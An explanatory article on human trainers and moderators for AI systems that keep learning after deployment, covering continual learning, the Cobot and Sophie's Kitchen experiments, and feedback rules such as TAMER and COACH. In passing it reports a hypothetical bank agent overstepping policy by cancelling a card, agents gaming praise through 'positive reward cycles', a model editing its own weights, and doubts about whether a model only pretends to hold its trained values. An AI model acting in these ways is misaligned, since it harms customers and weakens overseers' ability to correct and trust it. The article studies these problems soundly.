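# Human trainers for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

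## Learning after deployment and the points where a person can act

An AI system learns after deployment when using it causes a lasting change in its behaviour. The change may be in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, or in a memory that the system stores and consults. Researchers usually call this continual learning. Such a system can learn bad habits as well as good ones, so one proposal is to give it human trainers and moderators. Trainers shape what it learns through scores, comments, demonstrations or corrections, while moderators decide which interactions it may learn from and stop bad outputs. The proposal compares these people to mentors. What they can achieve depends on where in the process they can act, and most large language models in 2026 learn on a schedule that doesn't much resemble mentoring.

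### Training, weights and release

A language model is a network of simple units, with a weight on each connection that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start random. During the first stage of training, a program feeds the network vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the model better at predicting what comes next.

A model that predicts text well is not necessarily a good assistant, so developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, each result is given a number (the reward), and the training program adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The system's rule for choosing its next action is called its policy; in a chatbot, the model is the policy and a reply is an action. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but a reply to an upset customer has no score, so developers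 get one from people, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a sample of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot then trains on those predictions, so nobody has to read every practice reply. This training happens in large blocks before release, according to Transformer's explainer *Teaching AI to learn*, so a user who praises a chatbot's answer does not change its weights.

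At release, the developer picks a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), tests it and makes it available. After that, only the developer can change the weights of a closed model, but anyone can adjust those of an open-weight model, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. A business that downloads an open-weight model can therefore also train it.

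Most developers leave the weights fixed after deployment. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out that each later update would require an organisation to have training equipment and repeat its evaluation and safety checks. It would also risk catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new. The same weights carry many facts and skills, so changing them to add one can damage others. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large models.

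The usual remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old material in with the new. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model retained 19.3% of its first task after five later updates without rehearsal, and 84.8% with it. Even with rehearsal, the model recalled only 31.0% of 3,000 facts learned in sequence, about half the 61.2% recalled by a model trained on all of them together. A trainer who tests only the newest material would miss both this forgetting and the damage the updates did to abilities that no one had set out to change. Over a cycle of six tasks, the model lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a general test of common sense, and 3.0 to 4.7 points on three other tests.

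Fixed weights also keep safety tests valid. In a 2026 column for Mint, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal points out that a test before release describes a changing model only as it was on the day of the test. Fixed weights keep hostile users out of the training process as well. According to Transformer's explainer, bad actors could easily talk a model into racism if it updated on every piece of feedback, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably erode its original training too.

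### Three ways a released system can still change

The most direct way to keep a model learning after deployment is to update its weights frequently from live use. The maker of the code editor Cursor has done this at intervals of hours. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of the process built at Microsoft Research. Models played two text-based puzzle games without knowing the rules, and a model wrote notes from the records of play on what had worked and what had failed. A frozen copy of the model was given the notes and served as teacher. The model in training did not have the notes, but training moved its word-by-word probabilities towards the copy's until it played as if it did. The updated model then returned to the games, and the cycle repeated.

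Success rates rose over successive rounds, but the models were small (1.7 to 8 billion weights) and the games gave a plain-text description of the result of every move, which customers rarely provide. No person scored the play or picked the notes, and the team kept the last checkpoint of each round without comparing it with earlier ones. The researchers count the absence of human annotation as an advantage. A learning loop can evidently run without trainers or moderators, so anyone who wants them involved has to design a role for them.

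In periodic retraining, the developer logs conversations and users' reactions, selects from them, and trains a new model weeks or months later, usually with a new version number. This differs from live updating mostly in the interval between updates, but that interval determines how much a person can do. In a month, people can read a fair sample of the new data and argue about it, while in two hours they can look at a test result. A model's behaviour can also change without a new version name. Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*, cites a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June 2023, under an unchanged model name.

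The third way keeps the weights fixed and changes what surrounds them, such as stored information or written instructions. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, keeps information from past chats in a separate database and looks it up there, much as it would open an attached file. Panin reports that in 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool Claude Code and added an instruction to be brief, and that the instruction hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic made these changes itself, so they are not learning from use, but they show how much behaviour can change while the weights stay the same.

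External memory is easy for a human overseer to read, edit and delete, but it can lose information. Many coding assistants condense their notes whenever they reach the limit of how much text the model can take in at once. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that 36.8% of the knowledge survived three such condensations, compared with 80.4% when it was trained into the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested several methods on sequences of changing tasks. Methods that rewrite the model's prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but then did worse on later ones, while reinforcement learning during use coped best with changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning, where a program can verify the result, also improves how an agent uses its stored experience.

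### One mistake, from the conversation to the next release

A bank might have customers write to an AI agent, a language model that can look up and change accounts. A customer reports that a shop has charged her card twice. The agent treats this as fraud and cancels the card, but the bank's rule for a double charge by a known shop is to open a dispute and leave the card alone.

The loop starts when the system acts. If the bank requires approval before a cancellation, a moderator can refuse it. This refusal is an intervention, which means that a person blocks or replaces the system's action while it is operating. The customer can also object, and the agent may back down. Either way, a model with fixed weights and no memory will make the same mistake with the next customer.

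Next, the system records the interaction in what engineers call a trace. People at later stages can't recover anything the trace leaves out. If it kept the chat but omitted the account actions, they would see only a quick, polite conversation. At this stage, the customer may be able to refuse the use of her data, a moderator can remove private details or exclude the conversation, and a trainer can ask for fuller records.

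The customer may then press the thumbs-down button, or may give no feedback and phone the branch instead, which lets the bank infer that something went wrong. Neither signal shows what the system should have done, but a trainer who reads the trace can write that down.

Tablan and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on 97 simulated bank-service tasks. Another language model played the customer, and the agent could search about 700 policy documents. The agent attempted each task four times and wrote a lesson into an external memory after each attempt. With Mistral Large as its model, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without the memory when the feedback was only "right" or "wrong", and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

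These figures suggest that trainers who explain help more than users who only approve or disapprove, but they overstate the benefit of both. The agents saw the same tasks again, so one that had received the right answer could partly remember it. The verdicts came from a program that was never wrong. The three researchers also work for The Memory Company and were testing its memory system.

The fourth step is selection, where a moderator has the most influence. If forty other customers gave a thumbs-up to fast cancellations, their approval would outweigh one trainer's correction unless the feedback was sorted. The standard warning about skipping this step is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after hostile users taught it abuse. Software can do some of the sorting. The memory system in the bank experiment rejects malicious and low-value entries and merges duplicates, and no person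 curated its contents.

The developer or the bank then updates the system. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) sorts the ways to reuse logged interactions into three: fetching the old conversation when a similar one comes up, distilling it into an organised memory, or training it into the weights. In an organised memory, the correction might become a rule to open a dispute when a known shop has charged twice. To train the correction into the weights, a trainer has to supply examples. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models taught twenty facts one after another answered unseen questions better when trained on varied examples than on strict repetition. The trainer would therefore do better to describe double charges in a dozen settings than to repeat the same transcript.

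Reinforcement learning would give the cancellation a low reward and make cancellations less likely. If the trainer's examples do not distinguish double charges from theft, the agent may also become less likely to cancel stolen cards, which would be a worse mistake than the original one. The customer cannot influence training at this stage, and neither she nor the trainer can see how the new weights change the agent's behavior until someone runs the updated system.

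The last step, testing and release, is meant to catch that. The bank should test the updated agent on double charges, stolen cards and ordinary requests that it used to handle well. Trainers can supply difficult test cases, and a moderator can then approve the update, send it back or restore the previous checkpoint. Microsoft sells a version of this in Foundry, its platform for building AI agents. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) describes a feature, still in preview that November, that lets experts rate and comment on an agent's traces. Their comments feed an improvement loop, and customers compare each change with a baseline for quality, safety, speed and cost. Each improvement then becomes the next baseline. Losses too small to fail any single comparison can add up over many updates, so it would be prudent to keep the original baseline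 too.

Even researchers who take people out of the earlier steps tend to want a person at this one. In a preprint of November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors had a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that in eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew five, and that the best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Nobody has yet replicated the result. The researchers ask for a person to approve every model made this way.

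### Steering and supervising

A person in this loop can steer the system by changing what it learns, and so what it does later, or supervise it by stopping a bad output now. A moderator who blocks a wrongful card cancellation protects that customer but may have to block the same mistake tomorrow. If a trainer's correction reaches the update, it helps later customers, but not a customer whose card has already stopped working.

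Experiments tend to test one or the other. The bank simulation tested steering alone, since nobody could step in during a conversation and the agent saved its lessons only after the conversation had ended. On the first attempt, the learning agents did no better than the agent without memory, and every wrong action went through. By contrast, Microsoft's Decision-1.1, a model for routine choices in software, attaches a confidence score to each answer so that an application can hold back when the model is unsure. Holding back prevents some errors but doesn't teach the model anything.

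The error rate can therefore fall even when no one could have stopped the errors that remain, and a moderator can catch mistakes reliably without the system making fewer of them. Blocking mistakes can even keep the system from learning to avoid them. If a moderator blocks every wrongful cancellation and the log records only completed actions, the training data will contain no wrongful cancellations for the update to correct.

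### Released models in late 2026

According to public reporting up to late November 2026, no major laboratory has had a confirmed release of a model whose weights keep changing as people use it. The big developers were still replacing one fixed version with another, but at a faster pace. Between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released three Gemini 4 models. Fable 5.2 had a knowledge cutoff in June, five months before its release.

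xAI's Grok comes nearest to an exception. In February 2026 Elon Musk announced a test version that would learn rapidly and improve every week from use and feedback. The account in BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) comes from the blog of a shop for Tesla accessories, which infers from the weekly promise that xAI had found some form of continuous learning or quick retraining. A new fixed checkpoint every week would fit the announcement just as well.

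Smaller companies have gone further with open-weight models. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-employee start-up whose platform collects feedback from a client's working applications and automatically retrains the client's model on it. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. The founders say that people keep control of the training, and that this distinguishes their method from unsupervised self-improvement.

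Opinion is divided on how soon the large laboratories will follow. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In September, Patel (2026) asked in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what might hold AI back over the next ten years, and Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the developer Zyphra, included a failure to solve continual learning in his answer. The column in Mint attributes the delay to worries about safety, but only as a guess. For now, anyone who wants to guide a leading model after its release mostly works through its memory and instructions, or through feedback that may be used in the next version.

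## How people teach a learning machine, and how far mentoring is a fair comparison

The idea of educating a machine goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who wanted a computer to hold a conversation well enough to pass for a person. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write the program by hand, so he proposed writing a simpler program that simulated a child's mind and having people teach it. Half a century later, two experiments had ordinary computer users teach a machine, and the way they taught shows both why the comparison with mentoring is appealing and where it fails.

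### Turing's child machine

Turing thought an adult mind came from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. A programmer would have to supply only the first. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. He didn't expect the first design to be good, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another. This resembles evolution, but Turing expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a remedy.

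The teaching would start with rewards and punishments, which Turing defined by their effects. A punishment makes whatever happened shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward makes it more likely. The definition does not assume that the machine feels anything, and reinforcement learning still works on much the same principle. Turing taught one such machine a few things himself, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

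Turing also saw that teaching by scores alone is slow. A pupil who hears only yes or no learns the answer to at most one yes-or-no question from each signal. A learner would need three or four signals to find the right one of nine equally likely actions, even if the teacher never made a mistake. The method soon becomes hopeless for anything longer. Turing gave the example of a child guessing the text of the poem "Casabianca" and receiving a blow for every wrong guess.

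Turing's remedy was a second channel, which he called "unemotional". The teacher would use rewards and punishments to get the machine to obey orders in some language, and would then do most of the teaching in that language. Today's language models learn to handle language from text before anyone scores their replies, so in this respect they are easier to teach than Turing's machine would have been.

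Turing warned that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. To show how little behaviour can reveal, he described a small program of his that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. A language model is far more regular than that, or nobody could train it, but a trainer who knows it only by its replies has the same kind of problem. Turing added that learned behaviour is never completely certain, because if it were, the machine could not unlearn it. Since learned behaviour stays open to correction, even a good habit may occasionally fail.

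### A chat-room agent with 254 teachers

LambdaMOO was a text-based virtual world where users met in rooms and typed what they said and did. Cobot, a software agent, had been in its busy Living Room since September 1999, answering questions about who talked to whom. On 10 May 2000, Cobot's builders let it speak unprompted and learn from people's reactions. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe the experiment in *Cobot*.

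Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, or comment on the mood of the room. Four actions started a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from the Boston Globe's sports or politics section. The other two started a roll call, a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in. Users could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal. The program attributed each signal to Cobot's most recent action, even when the user was reacting to one of Cobot's answers, so some of the feedback was noise.

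Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. The researchers chose this design partly because different people wanted different things. Separate policies also kept each learning problem small, which helped Cobot learn quickly. Speed mattered because feedback would be scarce and users would lose interest if their training had no visible effect. The researchers also expected a few users to do most of the training and did not want them to decide how Cobot treated everybody else.

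In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, so about 95% of its actions drew no response. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One user, identified as User M, gave feedback 594 times, almost a fifth of the total.

Why most people gave so little feedback can't be determined from the logs, but the setting suggests several reasons. For many, Cobot was a passing curiosity. It spoke only every few minutes, to avoid annoying people, which left few chances to train it. In a full room, its behaviour also reflected the policies it had learned for everyone else there, which must have made the effect of a single reward hard to notice. And people who were content with Cobot had no reason to keep training it. Twenty feedback events spread over nine actions come to about two per action, too few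 to distinguish a stable preference from a passing one, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to random.

The dedicated few, whom the researchers call "parents", did change Cobot. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M came to choose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for a random choice among the nine actions. User S, with only 69 events, got Cobot to favour comments on the mood of the room, with probability 0.38 compared with 0.11 by chance. When M entered the Living Room, Cobot's actual behaviour shifted strongly towards M's taste, then became more even again when M left.

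Yet the experiment failed by the usual measure of reinforcement learning, because average reward fell. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a fuller account of the experiment, gives two explanations. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, so something that amused them at first could later irritate them. People also stopped rewarding Cobot once they got what they wanted. The second explanation has better support, since Users M and S both gave less feedback over time although Cobot's behaviour around them had come to match what they rewarded. The researchers admit that the effect of boredom is hard to measure.

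A developer who watches only the amount of approval cannot tell whether a user who gives less of it is satisfied or bored. Some later learning rules allow for feedback that fades as the learner improves, but approval remains an ambiguous measure of whether an update worked. Isbell and colleagues instead judged Cobot by comparing the actions each user had rewarded, the policy Cobot had learned for that user, and the actions it took when the user was present.

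LambdaMOO's residents could moderate Cobot as well as train it. Any user could stop it from speaking aloud for a while, and its owners and certain regulars could make it ignore a particular person. The builders added these controls because their initial precautions did not always keep the noise down. Some residents never welcomed Cobot, and they had to live with behaviour that others had trained.

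### What people try to say with a score

Cobot's users could teach it whatever they liked, so it is hard to say how well they taught. In Sophie's Kitchen, a video game built at the MIT Media Laboratory, everyone taught the same task. For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another, and these actions could lead to about 10,000 different situations. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

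Participants could train Sophie only by using the mouse to send it scores between −1 and +1, which they could do at any moment. The instructions described these scores as feedback. Participants could click on an object to show that a score was about it, but they could not act for Sophie or tell it what to do. They trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary and received between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task it then did alone. All but one succeeded in teaching it.

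The clicks on objects showed what people meant by their scores. Sophie's algorithm estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring in each situation, and used every score to correct the estimate for the action just taken. Under this method, a score about an object makes sense only if Sophie has just used that object. Yet for eight people, fewer than half of these scores concerned the last object used. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had achieved nothing by leaving it there, so the researchers concluded that the reward meant "use this next".

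The algorithm could not interpret such a message. It ignored which object the person had clicked, so if Sophie had just put down the spoon when someone rewarded the bowl, it raised its estimate for putting down the spoon. Many participants noticed after a while that these clicks had no special effect and stopped using them.

In a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) then changed the learner so that it could take guidance as well as feedback. The new version did significantly better on several measures in a second user study. People had been giving useful information from the start, but the first program had processed it as praise for something else.

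On average, 69.8% of the participants' rewards were positive, and most people gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of the session, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they stopped punishing her because it seemed to have no effect. A later version of Sophie undid its last action, where it could, when punished. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research papers, participants then felt less ignored and Sophie learned faster.

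Sophie's trainers also gave more feedback as the session went on, whereas Cobot's users gave less. In interviews, the trainers said they had realized their scores were helping, even though Sophie did not react at once. They had a definite goal, pay that depended on it, and a session that would soon end. A company can recreate some of these conditions for trainers it appoints, but it can't recreate them for customers by showing them a thumbs-up button.

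### Testing the comparison with mentoring

A mentor and a learner get to know each other over months or years. Cobot did a simple version of this by keeping User M's preferences between visits and acting on them whenever M was there. Sophie's trainers changed their methods as they worked out how it learned. This kind of familiarity is harder to build with a commercial language model. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, Goedecke says that a new employee grows familiar with a company's systems, while a model with frozen weights stays exactly as capable as on first use. That is too strong for an agent with an external memory, which improved in the bank simulation described earlier. But the developer can replace the model behind the memory, and what a trainer has learned about the old model may not hold for the new one.

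The scale is different too. A mentor's bad advice usually harms one person, whereas a bad correction trained into a model's weights reaches everyone who uses that version.

Trainers can explain their reasons to AI, as a mentor would, more easily than they could in 2000, because language models accept text, while Cobot and Sophie received only numbers. The *Manila Bulletin* column *Raise a child, not a god* (2025) argues that experts should teach AI through well-chosen problems, counterexamples and commentary, "not crowdsourced thumbs". The bank simulation supports at least part of this argument, since full corrections helped the agent more than verdicts did.

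Anthropic goes further and puts its general reasons in writing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out, in about 20,000 words, the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model. *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) discusses how Anthropic uses the document in both supervised training, where a model learns from examples, and reinforcement learning. The model therefore learns reasons through the same training methods as everything else it is trained on. A human learner can reject a reason and argue back. A model can also write an objection, but the objection changes its training only if someone at the developer acts on it.

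It is also hard to tell whether an AI system has absorbed the reasons it was given. The journalist Sigal Samuel asked Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads this work, how she could be sure that it shaped Claude's actual values and not just the ones Claude pretends to have. Askell replied that she wanted "more and better science" on this. A trainer faces the same doubt on a smaller scale when a banking agent explains the double-charge rule perfectly but then cancels the card.

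A good learner asks questions, and a revised version of Sophie did something similar. When several actions seemed equally good, it looked back and forth between the objects involved before acting. According to CogSci Summaries, participants gave it more guidance when it was uncertain and less when it was sure. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* recommends that learners make their state visible in this way, and says that designs suited to people's teaching habits make learning quicker and more effective. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, examines how a learner's behaviour can draw more and better feedback from its trainers.

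A language model can ask for help in words instead of using gaze. But Sophie's glances followed directly from its estimates, so they appeared when those estimates did not favour any one option. A chatbot's question is useful only if the model is likely to be wrong at that point, and an agent that confidently mistakes a double charge for fraud will not ask. Mathematical work on learners that consult a mentor tries to guarantee that they ask in time, though this takes up some of the mentor's attention.

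As a learner builds a record of good conduct, the mentor trusts them more and gives them more freedom. The nearest equivalent for AI is staged deployment, in which a developer releases a system to more people or for more tasks as it passes each stage. Manila Bulletin lists this among a parent's duties, along with audits, rate limits and a switch to turn the system off. But an update can change a system's behaviour overnight, which rarely happens to a person's character. A good record from one checkpoint is therefore weaker evidence about the next, and the trainer can't make up for that by inspecting the system's internals.

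A machine's trust in its teacher raises a problem that a human mentor seldom has. Turing imagined a machine that stored "Everything that teacher says is true" as an established fact and acted on it. Such a machine would obey anyone it took for the teacher. Cobot's builders avoided this by limiting any single user's influence on it.

The comparison with mentoring is weakest on transfer, the use of an old lesson in a new situation. Cobot showed a little of it. User O especially disliked roll calls when people had been repeating them, and Cobot's policy for O came to reflect that. User P followed Cobot to its own room and trained it there, apparently with different preferences from P's in the Living Room. But Cobot could draw such distinctions only from features its builders had chosen to record, such as the room and recent roll calls, and for most users it learned none.

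Language models seem to need more practice than people do. *Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes developers building many simulated environments in which a model practises a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. People generalise to a much wider range of tasks after far less practice. The letter suggests this may be because people learn continuously from feedback, or because they are better at handling information other than text.

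Patel (2025) goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that laboratories would not need to build in skills such as making financial models in Excel before release if their systems were close to learning on the job as people do. This is suggestive, but a company might train common skills in advance even if its models learned well, because customers want them on the first day. The heads of laboratories disagree about how serious the gap between models and people is. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence agrees with Patel that it is a major bottleneck, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been more hopeful. Either way, a trainer can't count on a single correction carrying over to similar cases, whereas a mentor can expect this of an apprentice.

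A mentor also expects to become unnecessary. Sophie no longer needed scores to complete one task, baking, and User M gradually stopped training Cobot. Neither case shows that the learner could cope with something new. M stopped because Cobot was producing the desired roll calls, and M had not examined how it would behave in any other situation.

Developers want more than this from a language model, because they can't write a rule for every case. In the interview *A New Kind of Entity*, Askell says that behaving well in cases nobody can anticipate seems to require a kind of thoughtfulness. She also acknowledges the worry that a model with values of its own will pursue them. Mentoring is meant to make a person more independent, and the mentor has no right to prevent that. The developer of an AI system, however, has to decide how much independence to allow, and can't decide this from improvements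 in the system's work alone.

### Raising an AI, for and against

Many writers prefer to compare people who teach AI to parents rather than mentors, and the dispute over this comparison has grown sharper since 2025. Its defenders say that it makes people take responsibility for what they build. Manila Bulletin argues that people should call AI systems children rather than gods or oracles, because we expect children to make mistakes and accept that they need rules. In *Moral Education of AI*, the psychologist Steven Hayes suggests that a list of prohibitions cannot cover every case, and that the harder work of moral education is to prepare a mind to choose well when nobody is giving it orders. Ben Goertzel, a researcher working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at most intellectual work), thinks raising "our AGI mind children" well is more important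 than stopping AGI.

In the Hacker News discussion of Goertzel's essay *Why "everyone dies" gets AGI all wrong*, a reader asked why people should succeed with machines if they cannot reliably raise grateful children. The objection carries weight against anyone who treats a good upbringing as a guarantee, but less against a programme that combines teaching with tests and the power to undo an update, which no parent has.

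Other critics object to how the parenting metaphor assigns responsibility. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, keeps the metaphor but changes the roles. Engineers are the early parents, and the companies that deploy a system are later ones. Users are like the community around a child, who influence it but are not responsible for it as a parent is. The reviewer finds the metaphor dangerous when it comes from someone who builds AI, because it lets developers blame users for how a system turns out, as an absent parent might blame the neighbourhood. This seems right, and it applies equally to mentoring. In the bank example, the customer who presses thumbs-down has not agreed to teach anyone and cannot see how her feedback is used. If the agent learns the wrong lesson from it, the bank and the developer are at fault because they chose what to train on.

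The image can also lead people to read too much into a model's words. When Samuel told Claude that she would be interviewing Askell, it asked her to find out whether Askell was proud of it. Samuel compares this to a child seeking a parent's approval, and introduces Askell as the nearest thing Claude has to a mother. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-host read the article aloud to ridicule it. We can't tell from Claude's request who is right, because a model trained on human writing, and on a long document about its own character, could produce it with or without anything like attachment. A trainer would be mistaken to take such a remark as a sign that the model has learned a lesson, and can easily avoid the mistake by checking how the model handles the next test case.

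The interviewer in *A New Kind of Entity* raised a different objection. Anthropic hopes that Claude will hold the values in its constitution as its own, as a parent might hope of a child. But a parent with complete control over a child's beliefs would be disturbing, and a developer comes much closer to that control. Human learners have some protection because they can doubt their mentor, consult somebody else or leave. A model can do none of these unless its developer allows it. Any check on what the trainers teach therefore has to come from other people, who need to be able to see the lessons and reject them.

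## Turning scores and comments into changed behaviour

A program has to turn a trainer's praise into a change in the system, and programs do this in different ways. Sophie's program wrongly treated a click on the bowl as praise for putting down the spoon. Even when a program credits the right action, the same series of scores can preserve a habit under one learning rule and erase it under another. The oldest rules accept only numbers, but newer ones also use words, either by training them into the weights or by storing them as notes.

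### Predicting the trainer's score

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2008, fits a reward model to one trainer's scores. The program describes the current situation as a list of numbers, and the reward model predicts the score the trainer would give each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. If the banking agent's reward model predicted −0.6 for cancelling the card and 0.7 for opening a dispute, the agent would open a dispute. When the trainer scores that action, the program moves its prediction part of the way towards the real score.

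Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards an action is likely to bring over time. TAMER counts only the next score, on the assumption that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. This avoids a problem with treating human feedback as ordinary reward. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which agents that did so fell into "positive reward cycles". A robot praised for every step towards a door, and not criticised for stepping back, can collect more praise by stepping back and forth than by going through the door.

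The assumption fails if the trainer scores only the immediate result. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, tested TAMER on a simulated grid of 100 squares, using formulas instead of people to give the feedback. TAMER learned well when the feedback showed whether each move matched the intended policy, and badly when the feedback was only the immediate reward for the move. A trainer using TAMER therefore has to praise a first step that brings little immediate reward but leads somewhere useful.

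### What happens when the trainer says nothing

People leave most actions unscored, so a rule's treatment of silence can matter as much as its treatment of praise. Consider a simple learner that keeps an estimate of the score each action deserves. Its step size is 0.2, which means that every new score moves the estimate a fifth of the way:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (score − old estimate)

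The estimate for an action starts at 0, and the trainer praises the action with a score of 1 each time. The estimate rises to 0.2, then to 0.36, and reaches about 0.89 after ten praises. The trainer is satisfied and stops. If the program counts each silence as a score of 0, the estimate loses a fifth of its value each time and falls to about 0.10 after ten silences. If another action has an estimate of 0.3, the program switches to it after the fifth silence, although the trainer never criticised the first action. A program that treats silence as no information skips the update, so the estimate stays at 0.89.

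This problem occurs in practice. Cobot's two most closely studied trainers went quiet in much this way once they had what they wanted. The original TAMER avoids the problem by updating its reward model only when the score is not zero, according to the pseudocode that Shah and colleagues give for the 2008 version. The trainer can therefore leave a well-trained agent alone, but can't use a zero to mark an action as mediocre, because the program treats a zero and a missing score identically. Later versions differ in other ways, such as how they divide a score among recent actions, so a trainer would be wise to check how a particular version handles silence.

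Ignoring silence is safe but discards information, since silence often means something. Suppose a trainer criticises 90% of mistakes, praises only 20% of correct actions, and never praises a mistake or criticises a correct action. Silence then follows 80% of correct actions and 10% of mistakes, so it is fairly strong evidence of approval. With a trainer who praises freely and is reluctant to criticise, silence would suggest disapproval. MacGlashan and colleagues mention a method called SABL that includes estimates of how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism, and can learn them. Learning them requires enough data on each trainer, which most of Cobot's users would not have supplied.

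### Praise as a comparison

TAMER also works best if a trainer's score for an action stays the same as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to test whether people score this way. Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told participants, and showed them with examples, that the dog was already "bad" at this (it walked straight through the green squares), "alright" (it took a needlessly long detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

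The dog followed a script and did not learn. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, took the long detour or behaved well, depending on the participant's group. In the third it always took the detour, so all participants scored the same first step and only the dog's history differed. The step averaged 9.8 from those who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour twice, and −10.8 from those who had seen a good dog. People evidently praised the step if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise.

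COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the learning rule that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, treats a score as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose. In the bank example, suppose cancelling the card after a double charge is worth 0, asking the customer for details is worth 5, and opening a dispute is worth 10. For an agent that always cancels, V is 0, so asking for details has an advantage of 5 and deserves praise. Once the agent always opens a dispute, V is 10, and asking for details has an advantage of −5. Opening a dispute now has an advantage of 0, so a trainer who scores by advantage will stop praising it.

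Advantage only roughly matches how people score behaviour. A dog that repeats its usual detour performs the same as its current policy, so the advantage of its first step is zero, yet participants scored it well below zero. They seem to have punished the dog for staying mediocre as well as for getting worse.

COACH has no model of the trainer. It uses each score to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

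Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, f is the feedback, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it in the opposite direction. When the trainer says nothing, f is 0 and θ doesn't change.

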